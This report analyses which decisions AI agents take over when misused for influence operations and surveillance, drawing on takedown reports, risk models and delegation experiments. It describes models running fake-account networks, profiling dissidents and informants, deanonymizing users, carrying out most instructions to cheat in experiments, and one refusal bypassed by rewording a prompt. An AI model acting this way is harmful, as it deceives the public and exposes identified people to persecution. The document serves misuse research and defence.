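# Which Delegated Decisions Raise Risk Most When AI Agents Are Misused

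## What a misuse pipeline is and what it means to delegate a decision

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it or that it is coordinated. Governments, political parties, exile movements and advertising firms working for clients all run such operations. Most use inauthentic accounts, which are social media accounts made to look as if they belong to ordinary, independent people or outlets. For example, a hundred of these accounts might post the same opinion about an election in one week, and a reader would mistake it for public feeling.

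Definitions of influence operations differ in wording but agree that they involve concealment. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) includes any effort to influence public debate or decision-making that relies at least partly on covert activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) similarly describes deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics by people who hide their identity or intentions. Neither definition requires the message to be false. In 2016, for example, Russian military intelligence used an invented activist to leak genuine emails it had stolen from the Democratic National Committee, the governing body of the US Democratic Party.

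Operations of this kind long predate generative AI. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm", rented offices in St Petersburg in 2013 and had staff posting under false names. According to *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), automated accounts were then cheap but repetitive and bad at conversation, while human writers were plausible but slow and expensive. Language models weaken that trade-off. A model connected to tools and memory also becomes an agent, which can take several actions in pursuit of a goal. The operator, the person or organisation that sets the aim, can then delegate decisions as well as writing.

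### The five stages

A misuse pipeline is the sequence of stages an operator goes through to turn a harmful aim into an effect. An influence operation can be divided into five stages.

Target selection is the choice of whom to reach and on what subject. The target may be a country, a constituency, an online community or one journalist. Content generation produces what the targets will see, from short comments to whole news articles and biographies of fictitious reporters. Distribution puts the material in front of them, and includes the accounts and websites that carry it, the timing, and the choice of which conversations to join. Evasion means avoiding detection or recovering from it. Adaptation means changing targets, messages or tactics in response to results.

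Adaptation and evasion are easy to confuse because both involve a change of course, but they differ in the signal that prompts the change. When Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, blocked the fake news sites of a Russian operation nicknamed Doppelganger, the operators created hundreds of new domains. That was evasion, even though they had "adapted" in the everyday sense. Dropping a story because readers ignored it would have been adaptation. The same technique can serve either purpose. An operator who posts several versions of an image may want to learn which ones the platform removes, or which ones people share.

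Outsiders sometimes can't determine why operators changed tactics. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi that switched, within weeks, from an awkward Japanese hashtag to a more idiomatic one. The operators may have wanted better Japanese, but they also reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of their accounts in the first few days, which would also be a reason to abandon the old hashtag.

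The stages need not run in order. Evasion happens alongside the other stages, and operators adapt by returning to an earlier stage with new instructions. Some operations skip stages and just post content and hope it works.

### Where staged models come from

The practice of dividing an attack into stages comes from the military, where a "kill chain" is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications professionals, Eric Hutchins, Michael Cloppert and Rohan Amin of the arms maker Lockheed Martin applied the idea to computer intrusions in 2011. The idea appeals to defenders because an attacker has to complete the chain, so breaking one link can stop the attack or at least part of it.

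Researchers on influence operations then built their own chains. The DISARM framework, which grew out of an earlier scheme called AMITT, is a shared catalogue of the techniques operators use, such as creating fake profiles and groups, with a companion catalogue of countermeasures. In *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, Nimmo and Hutchins (2023) argue that each existing model fitted one kind of abuse, while real operations mix them. Ghostwriter, for instance, combined hacking with disinformation. Their alternative, the Online Operations Kill Chain, draws on Meta's investigations and has ten links meant to fit espionage, fraud and influence alike. It starts earlier than most chains because an operator usually needs an internet address, an email account and a profile before scouting can begin.

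Olejnik and colleagues use a different set of ten phases to run a simulation in which AI agents campaign among artificial citizens. The table sorts both sets into the five stages.

| Stage | Phases in Olejnik and colleagues | Links in Nimmo and Hutchins |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | Reconnaissance | Gathering information |
| Content generation | Narrative design; content production | None |
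| Distribution | Infrastructure; laundering; integration; amplification | Acquiring assets; indiscriminate engagement; targeted engagement; compromising assets |
| Evasion | None | Disguising assets; testing platform defences; evading detection; enabling longevity |
| Adaptation | Adaptation; evaluation | None |
| Outside the five | Absorption | Coordinating and planning |

Some placements are debatable. "Laundering" in the simulation means relaying material through other accounts, which spreads it and can also obscure its origin. "Absorption" is when the audience encounters material already in circulation, and the operator does little. "Coordinating and planning" is close to what later sections treat as orchestration, which means deciding what the parts of an operation do and when, across several accounts, agents or stages.

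The empty cells reflect what each group of researchers could observe or simulate. Nimmo and Hutchins wrote for investigators who chase accounts, and they include only behaviour that an investigator can observe or demonstrate with high confidence. They therefore have four links about concealment and survival but none about learning from an audience, which operators do out of investigators' sight. Olejnik and colleagues simulate the whole environment, so they can watch a campaign revise its guidance, but they list platform moderation among the things still to add, so their operators have little to evade. Evidence from investigators is therefore likely to show evasion far better than adaptation.

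### Tasks, decisions and degrees of delegation

A delegated decision is a choice that the operator leaves to a model, whereas a task is work the model does after a person has chosen. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operation that used Claude, the company's model, to help run more than a hundred accounts on Twitter/X and Facebook. Claude wrote replies in the voice of each persona, which would have been a task if a person had picked the posts and ordered the replies. But the operator also had Claude decide whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post. That was a delegated decision, and leaving it to Claude spared the operator from reading the posts.

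The amount of text a model produces is a poor measure of how much decision-making an operator has delegated to it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Kenyan operator who ordered tweets in batches of exactly fifty after supplying the topic, talking points and hashtags, so the model wrote a great deal but decided very little. Automation is not the same as delegation either. A script that uploads videos on a schedule runs unattended, but its author made all of its choices in advance.

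Every task contains small choices, such as which adjective to use, but a choice is worth treating as a decision only if a different answer would change whom the operation reaches, what it claims, where the claim appears or whether the accounts survive. An operator can delegate more or less of each decision, and four degrees of delegation are enough to describe the cases.

1. The model advises. It offers options or a recommendation and a person chooses. A Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic asked Claude which staff writers to keep and which to dismiss.
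2. The model executes orders. A person makes each choice and the model acts on it, sometimes with tools. In one Russian espionage campaign, Claude ran commands inside victims' networks while a human made each individual targeting decision.
3. The model decides within limits. The operator fixes the aim, the personas and the permitted actions, and the model picks among them case by case, as in the operation with a hundred accounts.
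4. The model runs unsupervised. It goes on choosing and acting for hours or days, and no person reviews one step before the next.

Strictly speaking, delegation starts at the third degree, but the boundary is blurry because an operator who accepts every recommendation has in effect handed over the decision. The degrees apply to individual decisions, not whole operations. One operator may choose the target country, take advice on slogans and leave every reply to the model.

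Actual cases fall across this range. Anthropic found hacking operations near the autonomous end, where groups of agents scouted, broke into and stole data from several victims at once, but people were still heavily involved in picking targets, reviewing results and turning the proceeds into money. Among influence operations, one network tied to an Iranian exile movement used a shared agent whose memory files held banned words, approved sources and rules for managing accounts. The agent could therefore keep producing content without a person directing each session, though a human committee still approved the output. More autonomy did not necessarily mean more harm, since several of the most serious intrusions in the same set of cases came from operations in which a person directed every step.

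### The Breakout Scale

Comparing how much each decision adds to the threat requires a measure of how well an operation did. The usual measure is the Breakout Scale, which uses six categories to rate how far an operation spread beyond its own accounts.

Nimmo chose to measure spread because an operation's effect is so hard to observe while it is under way. Outsiders seldom know what the operator wanted. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston and invited one side to bring firearms. Fewer than a dozen protesters and about 60 counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt. We don't know whether that pleased the organisers. Measuring changes in sentiment requires repeated polling, and many other things affect opinion on large political questions. Raw audience figures can also mislead. The often-quoted estimate that 126 million Americans could have seen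 the agency's Facebook content leaves out every other platform and doesn't measure how the content affected anyone.

An observer can follow a message as it passes from one community to another. The insertion point is where the operator first plants the message. A breakout happens when people outside the operation carry it somewhere new.

A Category One operation stays on one platform and does not break out there. A Polish operation in 2017 produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes, and its traffic had fallen to zero within a couple of hours. A Category Two operation either breaks out on a single platform or posts on many platforms without breaking out on any. The Chinese network Spamouflage, as Nimmo found it in 2019 and 2020, was the second kind. It had hundreds of accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but the reactions to its posts came from its own members.

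An operation is in Category Three when it has breakouts on several platforms but has not reached the mainstream press. Few operations stay there long, because stories that spread that widely tend to attract reporters. The QAnon conspiracy theory passed through this category before newspapers covered it. In Category Four, the message reaches traditional media. The Internet Research Agency achieved this in January 2017, when the *Los Angeles Times* embedded two of its tweets in an article as if they came from ordinary Americans.

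Category Five is for operations amplified by celebrities, including politicians. Nimmo's example is a September 2016 campaign speech in which Donald Trump repeated a debunked claim that Google was suppressing bad news about Hillary Clinton. The Russian state outlet Sputnik had published a long article on the claim two weeks earlier. Category Six is for operations that trigger a policy response or other concrete action, or that call for violence. The leak of the Democratic emails qualifies because the party's chair resigned over it. The Houston rallies also qualify because people were invited to bring guns. The top category therefore reflects urgency as well as reach, so an operation with a tiny audience can enter it.

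A rating describes an operation at one moment. The Internet Research Agency had little organic breakout in 2014, reached Category Six in 2016, and was back to limited breakout on a single platform by October 2019.

The scale has two weaknesses that matter for judging AI. First, it measures only potential impact, as Nimmo acknowledges, since a politician may repeat a message and persuade nobody. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) treats reach as an intermediate variable and defines an effect as a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened without the operation. Second, *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns seeking virality but is limited for other operations. The exile network with the shared agent, for example, cloned a real activist's Telegram account and held live conversations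 with his contacts, who apparently did not know that an AI was involved. It rates Category Two, but that rating is of very little use for assessing a deception aimed at a few dozen people.

### Takedown reports as evidence

Most of what the public knows about operators' use of AI comes from takedown reports, in which an AI company or a platform describes an operation it found and removed. AI companies' reports are especially useful because these companies, unlike social media platforms, have access to the prompts. When an operator asks a chatbot for a plan, a list of targets and fifty posts, the prompts show which choices the operator kept and which the operator delegated to the model.

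AI companies and social media platforms each see part of an operation. AI companies can watch operators build it, but Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see what happens once the operation is live. A social media platform sees the accounts, posts and reactions, but not how the content was produced. Outside researchers fill some of the gap, and Nimmo and Hutchins argue that teams should share information for this reason. Even so, investigators often can't connect the two parts. OpenAI matched batches of comments from one ChatGPT user to posts by a range of accounts on X and Telegram, but could not establish how the text got from one to the other. This is a problem for a study of delegation because the missing step is distribution. Sometimes the only figures come from the operator. A platform for manipulating Malaysian politics showed engagement in the millions on its own dashboards, but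 Anthropic could not verify those figures.

Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it had found and warns that they are not typical misuse. A company can have other reasons to publish a case. OpenAI devoted a full report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), to activity it had placed in Category One, and the targets included American data centres and OpenAI itself. Published cases in which models make decisions therefore show that such delegation happens, but not how common it is. The cases also lag behind the technology. The influence operators in Anthropic's 2026 set used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the stronger Fable and Mythos classes.

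The same companies rate the impact, and they do not always apply Nimmo's scale as he wrote it. An automated operation in Bangladesh, which Anthropic tracks as threat group GTG-54006, produced invented news for livestreams. Anthropic put it in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels across three platforms, but it reported no evidence of a wider audience. Nimmo defines an operation on many platforms without breakout as Category Two. The higher rating would be correct if independent people ran those channels, but Anthropic did not establish that they did.

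Low ratings also need care, because a company that removes an operation early cuts short whatever reach it might have gained. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles through about 70 invented news sites, and almost nobody reacted. Anthropic says it intervened before the network could build an authentic audience, so we can't tell from its Category Two rating whether the operation was weak or needed another year.

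The largest gap is operations run on models that no AI company hosts. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, run it privately and strip out its safeguards. OpenAI learned of the campaign against Takaichi only because a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT for help with it. The user first asked for help planning the campaign, and the model refused. About two weeks later the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was plainly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. According to OpenAI, other status reports from this user described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

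## How to measure the risk that one delegated decision adds

We can rank delegated decisions by how much expected harm changes when a model makes the decision instead of a person and the rest of the operation stays the same. Expected harm is the average harm across all the ways the operation might turn out, weighted by how likely each one is.

The risk added by one delegated decision is a narrower measure than uplift, which compares an operator with AI to the same operator without it. If an operator's staff already use a chatbot to write posts, the operator has gained most of the uplift in writing. If the operator then lets the model choose which posts to publish, only the resulting change in risk counts as the risk added by that decision. That change can be negative, since the model may choose worse than the person it replaced.

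### A formula and a worked example

A simple formula for expected harm is:

Expected harm = (budget ÷ cost of one campaign) × chance of success × harm per success

The cost of one campaign is the sum of the costs of its five stages, so the term in brackets is the number of campaigns the operator can afford. "Success" needs a definition that outsiders can check. For an influence operation, success could mean reaching real people beyond the operation's own accounts.

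Delegation can change any part of the formula. It can make a stage cheaper, so the same budget funds more campaigns. It can raise the chance of success, for instance if a model is better than a person at picking which conversations to join. It can also raise the harm per success if the model finds a more damaging target.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. One campaign costs 10 for target selection, 50 for content, 25 for distribution, 10 for evasion and 5 for adaptation, or 100 in total. The operator has a budget of 10,000, and each campaign has a 2% chance of success.

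| What the operator delegates | Cost per campaign | Campaigns | Chance of success | Expected successes | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 2% | 2 | 1 |
| Content, which becomes free | 50 | 200 | 2% | 4 | 2 |
| Distribution, which becomes free | 75 | 133 | 2% | 2.7 | 1.33 |
| Both | 25 | 400 | 2% | 8 | 4 |
| Distribution, which becomes free and reaches more real people | 75 | 133 | 6% | 8 | 4 |
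| Both, with the better reach | 25 | 400 | 6% | 24 | 12 |

If delegation only saves money, delegating content adds the most risk because content takes up half the budget. But if a model that handles distribution also raises the chance of reaching real people from 2% to 6%, delegating distribution alone multiplies expected harm by 4 and ranks first instead. Distribution ranks above content whenever the model raises that chance above 3%.

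If target selection cost nothing, an operator could afford 11% more campaigns, and if adaptation cost nothing, 5% more. Delegating either of these cheap stages can therefore add much to the threat only if the model chooses better than a person would or can make choices that the operator had no time to make.

### Order and bottlenecks

How much delegating a stage adds to the risk depends on what the operator has already delegated. In the example, making distribution free multiplies the number of campaigns by 1.33 if people still write the content, but by 2 if content is already free, because distribution is then half of the remaining cost. Making adaptation free increases the number of campaigns by 5% if it is the first stage made free, but by 25% if content and distribution already cost nothing.

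The risk that one stage adds therefore has no single correct value. A common compromise is the Shapley value, which averages a stage's contribution over every order in which the operator could have delegated the stages. Suppose the operator delegates content and distribution and gets the better reach, so that expected harm rises from 1 to 12. Content adds 1 if it is delegated first and 8 if second, for an average of 4.5. Distribution adds 3 if first and 10 if second, for an average of 6.5. The averages sum to 11, the full increase.

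The formula also treats money as if it moved freely between stages, so that whatever the operator saves on writers buys more of everything else. Some operators can't shift their savings this way. If a team can write 500 posts a day but has only enough accounts to publish 100, distribution is its bottleneck, and free writing won't raise its output until it gets more accounts. Most real operations probably fall between these two cases, because money buys accounts, but not instantly or without limit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, advises companies to look for these bottlenecks when they assess how a model could help an attacker.

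Every stage costs something, because models cost money to run. If all five stages cost nothing, the formula would give an infinite number of campaigns, but in practice something else, such as accounts or the audience's attention, would run out first.

### Speed, scale and depth

AI companies that investigate misuse have looser measures. Anthropic examines uplift by speed, scale and depth. For example, one affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

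Speed and scale mostly correspond to the number of campaigns in the formula. Depth corresponds better to harm per success, since an intruder who gets further into a network can steal more. Speed may also raise the chance of success if the attacker finishes before anyone reacts. The approach is limited because nobody observes the same operation without AI. Anthropic's claim that a campaign would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier is therefore an informed guess. The three measures also describe a whole operation, so they don't show how much risk each delegated decision added.

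Anthropic adds that cheaper attacks make less valuable targets worth pursuing. Twice as many campaigns should therefore cause less than twice the harm, because the extra campaigns go to these targets.

Anthropic also has a numerical risk score, which Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) applied in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* to 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. An account can get up to 35 points for the actor's intent, skill and evasion, up to 35 for how far the model and its interface could enable the harm, and up to 30 for actual or potential impact. The number of attack techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (0.27). An espionage group called GTG-1002 got the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts used. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to orchestration, since the group had built a system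 in which the model chained the steps and decided what to probe next.

That is a good reason not to measure delegation by counting the tasks a model performs. But the score adds its parts instead of multiplying them, so it doesn't measure expected harm. An account with no impact could still score 70.

### Step-by-step models of cyber attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to fill in a formula of this kind. It contains nine models of different hacking attacks, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success.

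The researchers estimated the chance of success by multiplying the chances that each step works, given that the previous step worked. They took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 tactics that attackers use, and kept only those whose failure would end the attack.

One model covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, in which criminals steal and encrypt a firm's data and demand payment. Murray and colleagues assume that without AI, 10 criminal groups would each make 200 attempts a year. Each attempt would have a 6.4% chance of success, and each successful attack would cause about $0.8 million in damage. That comes to 128 successful attacks and $102 million in damage a year.

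They then asked how these values would change if the attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities. Nine security experts made estimates for the small-firm ransomware model, discussed them, and estimated again. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, adopts this procedure to reduce overconfidence.

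Doing this for one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's own summary of the project. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers instead prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts. Finally, they repeatedly drew random values from all the estimates to get a range of outcomes for each scenario.

The AI systems of late 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected damage from amateur phishing rose the most, which the simulated experts attributed to AI's help with researching recipients and personalising emails. No single factor explained the increase in every scenario. AI increased both the quantity and the quality of attacks, although the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest driver.

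Expected damage fell in two scenarios, elite espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools could slow down or mislead an attacker. Part of the fall was an artefact of their giving narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average. Still, their reasoning is plausible, and delegating a decision can make an operation less effective.

The estimates are very uncertain. For small-firm ransomware with late-2025 AI, the simulated experts' most likely figure was about $103 million a year, with 5th and 95th percentiles of $8.8 million and $1.75 billion. For an AI that could solve every benchmark task, the most likely figure was $196 million, with percentiles of $30 million and $2.9 billion. The $103 million figure is close to the $102 million baseline, but this doesn't mean that AI had no effect, because the baseline is a product of best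 guesses, while the later figure is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is much higher. The human experts expected far larger increases than the simulated ones, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Comparisons between steps may be more useful than the totals. To find the bottlenecks, SaferAI took the logarithm of each step's chance of success and calculated its share of the sum. For example, steps with chances of 50%, 80% and 90% account for about 68%, 22% and 10% of the difficulty. Without AI, gaining higher privileges on a machine was a bigger obstacle for the ransomware groups than moving between machines, but with late-2025 AI the order was reversed. Getting into the network was the second-largest obstacle in both cases, but it became relatively less important for an AI that could solve every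 benchmark task. Any ranking of stages therefore depends on what the models available at the time can do.

### Where the calculations fail

Murray and colleagues also used Shapley values to divide the increase in risk among its causes. Their factors multiply, so the order of delegation no longer mattered once they converted the gains to logarithms. This works only if the factors are independent, and in real operations they aren't. For example, better targeting can make the same post more persuasive. Posting a large volume of content may get accounts noticed, which lowers the chance of success for every campaign that uses them.

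A commenter on SaferAI's summary raised a similar objection. The commenter would rather ask experts directly for the total damage, because attackers will make many more attempts if an attack proves very profitable, and defenders will spend more if they are losing a lot of money. The SaferAI researchers conceded that their models leave out these reactions. They replied that experts find narrow questions easier, that narrow questions show where experts disagree, and that modelling the dependencies would require still more uncertain estimates.

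The commenter has a strong case about totals, but a single overall figure doesn't help rank stages because it doesn't show where the risk comes from. The reactions could still distort a ranking. For example, platforms may respond quickly to a surge in volume but slowly to a few convincing accounts. The formula would then overrate any stage where delegation only adds volume.

Costs and frequencies are also poorly known. Murray and colleagues found no direct data on how many attacks a ransomware group attempts, because failed attacks leave little public record. They estimated 150, 350 and 400 a year by different methods and settled on 200, with a plausible range of 75 to 500. Influence operators rarely disclose their budgets, and the ranking in the worked example depends on how those budgets are divided. If content cost 20 and distribution 55, free content would multiply the number of campaigns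 by only 1.25 and free distribution by 2.2, without any improvement in reach.

Success is also rarely all or nothing. Murray and colleagues treat each step as either working or failing, which is a simplification even for hacking. An influence operation can reach any of six categories on the Breakout Scale, and a fuller calculation would give each category its own probability and harm.

Rare, severe outcomes can dominate average harm. The insurer Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) attributes 73% of losses in the first half of 2026 to ransomware, which made up 5.8% of claims. The average loss per ransomware claim was therefore about 44 times that of other claims. Suppose, for illustration, that 99 of every 100 successful influence campaigns do 1 unit of harm and the remaining one does 1,000. The average is about 11 units, nearly all of it from the one severe case. If a model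 chose targets well enough to make two in 100 severe, expected harm would almost double with the same number of campaigns.

The opposite mistake is to look only at disasters. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* points out that AI companies' safety frameworks usually focus on single large events, while cybercrime causes harm through many scattered incidents. Influence operations could plausibly cause harm in both ways.

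### What people contribute besides labour

In the formula, a person is only a cost, but the people who work for an operation can also refuse orders, talk to outsiders, and make or catch mistakes. When a model replaces them, the operator no longer pays their wages or faces these obstacles.

The best experimental evidence on refusal comes from *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), a set of 13 experiments published in *Nature*. In the first study, 597 people privately saw the results of ten die rolls and earned as many cents per roll as the number reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, and about 95% of them were honest. The others delegated the reporting to a machine. About 75% were honest when they had to write explicit rules for it, about half when they chose example data to train it, and only about 15% when they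 set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty under each method was much the same as in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how morally uncomfortable each way of delegating feels. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine, without spelling out the lie as they would have to when writing a rule to report a 6 for every roll.

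The next experiments tested the agents who receive the orders. A further 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents, and 975 others acted as the human agents, with a financial incentive to comply. A second version used a tax task, in which participants declared their earnings and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully. The four language models tested, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, carried out about 95% of them in the dice task and 60% in the tax task. Giving each type of agent the instructions meant for the other made little difference, so the wording of the requests didn't cause the gap.

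People asked for about as much cheating from machines as from humans, but machines and humans differed greatly in how much they obeyed. The requests showed no clear difference in the dice task, and in the tax task people intended machines to declare 83% of income and humans 85%.

The effect on the person giving orders is probably the one that carries over least to organised operators. Someone who runs a hundred fake accounts has already accepted the deception and doesn't need an indirect way to ask for it. The effect might matter more for clients or for employees of an ordinary advertising agency, who could ask a model for "more engagement" without ordering a lie.

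The gap in obedience is more relevant, but the experiment probably overstates how large it would be in an organised operation. The human agents were ordinary participants playing for small sums, whereas a troll farm can hire willing people and dismiss the rest. If staff would carry out 40% of dishonest orders and a model 95%, replacing the staff with the model multiplies the number carried out by 2.4. If the operator has already selected staff who carry out 90%, the increase is about 6%. Köbis and colleagues also note that their tasks gave participants no chance to work in teams or collude, as people in organised operations normally do.

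Models can refuse too. The Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real individuals as militants so that security forces would act against them. According to Anthropic, Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. In the experiments, the most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions. A company that hosts a model could add such a ban automatically, but an operator running an open-weight model would have no reason to. Operators can also choose a different agent. When Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent based on its past reports, people preferred dishonest agents, and they were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

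Leaks are harder to quantify. In 2015 Lyudmila Savchuk, who had taken a job at the Internet Research Agency to expose it, told journalists how it worked. An operation with fewer employees has fewer people who could do that. But Köbis and colleagues suggest that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to humans, and the company running a hosted model can read the prompts sent to it. The operator avoids both risks only by running a model privately.

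Delegating a decision to a model could increase or reduce mistakes. A model doesn't get tired or post from the wrong account out of boredom, but nobody may be there to notice when it misreads a situation. Its mistakes are also likely to be more alike across accounts than those of a hundred employees, which makes the accounts easier to connect. In the worked example, free content doubles the number of campaigns, but if such mistakes cut the chance of success from 2% to 1%, the operator would be no better off.

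## Choosing targets

An operator choosing targets decides which audience to address, such as the voters in one constituency, and which individuals, if any, to single out, such as a journalist to discredit or a dissident to watch. Someone also has to decide which people get which messages. A model can take over any of these decisions. Delegating them plausibly adds little to the risk from mass persuasion but a lot to the risk of harm to identified people.

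### Audiences

The most elaborate audience targeting among Anthropic's 2026 cases was in Malaysia. A platform that Anthropic tracks as GTG-84005 and links to an Istanbul technology company offered clients a full service for manipulating elections. Its developers used Claude to build a system that used census data and millions of voter records to profile voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. It focused on race, religion and royalty, especially sensitive subjects in Malaysian politics. The platform also had about 1,000 fake X accounts, a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse, and invented dossiers about an opposition politician and civil society groups.

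Even so, Anthropic found no sign that real communities picked up the material, and it rated the operation Category Two. The most likely reason is that the platform had no equally precise way to deliver its messages. A fake account on X can't post only to one constituency's voters. Its posts reach whoever follows it or happens to see them, so detailed knowledge of a constituency is of limited use. The rating may also reflect the operation's short life, since the news site's domain dates from May 2026 and Anthropic removed the account by the end of August.

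People seem to have kept the final choice of targets. Claude helped build the software, but whoever used the dashboard set the number of artificial views for each target. One request was for a million views on the Malaysian prime minister's account.

Operators would rarely gain much by delegating the choice of audience, because the audience usually follows from the aim. The person behind the invented news in Bangladesh wanted to help the Awami League party, and so targeted its rural supporters. Choosing which constituencies to target could matter in a close election, but a person can identify the marginal seats from published results in an afternoon.

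Models help more with sorting people into finer groups. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account tied to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each author's location, political leanings and demographic group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural), with a confidence rating for each answer. The briefings, written in formal Arabic, recommended counter-narratives for the client to spread. This was a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that the vendor had moved on to real targets. But a record of where someone lives and whether they oppose the government is as useful for finding that person as for aiming messages at people like them.

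### Individuals

The exile network with the shared agent, GTG-84006, collected this kind of record about people inside Iran. Anthropic links the network to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an opposition movement. The network's members scraped more than 500 social media channels and grouped the people they found by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history.

The network cloned an activist's Telegram account and had the agent read about 8,400 of his posts to prepare it to impersonate him. The network built psychological dossiers on dozens of people from about 51,944 archived messages in its conversations with his contacts. It also used the impersonation to send an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. A person chose whom to impersonate, and that choice determined most of the other targets, because the activist's contacts came with his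 account. Anthropic does not establish who decided which contacts to build dossiers on.

Iranian security agencies used Claude to look for opponents. In a case that Anthropic calls GTG-34007, one unit ran a network analysis of 155,216 tweets and ended up with 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. The unit belonged to an organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. Its officers kept their findings in a shared system, where a person's file listed their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts and had a tab labelled "action".

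Anthropic's report is unclear about who made the final choice of those 39 accounts. In one passage the unit selected them, and in another they came from the analysis. The difference may not matter much in practice. Probably no one read 155,216 tweets to check whether the analysis had missed or misjudged someone, so any officers who approved the list would have been choosing only among people the model had already picked out.

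A Chinese operator used Claude to find informants in Syria who could report on Uyghur units in the new Syrian Army. Anthropic tracks the operator as GTG-14010 and believes with low confidence that they are a contractor for Chinese state security. The operator extracted messages in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude then profiled people who might be open to an approach because of money trouble, separation from their families or disillusionment, and scored how approachable each one seemed. The operator paid particular attention to people with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese authorities could threaten.

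The operator apparently decided whom to approach, but depended on Claude to communicate with them. Claude drafted messages in Syrian Arabic, translated the replies as they came in and advised on what to say next. The operator spoke no Arabic, so couldn't easily tell whether Claude had understood a candidate correctly. The only check Anthropic describes was to have Claude play an Arabic-speaking "expert" and review its own messages.

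The model came closest to making the final choice in a Chinese police case, GTG-14021. A police academy student asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese state's term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but the student tried a different prompt, and that single prompt produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control" and proposed a measure for each. "Control" could mean intercepting people before they filed a petition, summoning them for coercive questioning, or closely monitoring their movements and communications. The police would still have had to act on the list, and Anthropic does not report whether they did.

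In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, argues that AI makes state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. He is probably right about the categories of people targeted, since Uyghurs, petitioners and exiles were targets long before language models existed, but cheaper analysis lets a state pick out more individuals within each category. According to Anthropic, a Chinese religious affairs intelligence unit that once needed many teams of analysts now runs as a single office and produces thousands of investigations a month. Its targets range from Catholic cardinals to private citizens, many of whom analysts presumably would not have spent time on before.

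### Finding the person behind an account

Many people who criticise a government or an employer online use a pseudonym. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an agent with web search could identify pseudonymous users. So that they could check the agent's answers, they chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to the agent.

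The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338, or 67%. It named the wrong person in 25 cases, so about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, whereas a human investigator could need hours.

People who link to their LinkedIn profiles aren't trying to hide, so these users were easier to find than most pseudonymous ones. The researchers also tried a harder set, partly redacted interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published. Of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine correctly and got two wrong. This set had no answer key, so the researchers judged the matches themselves.

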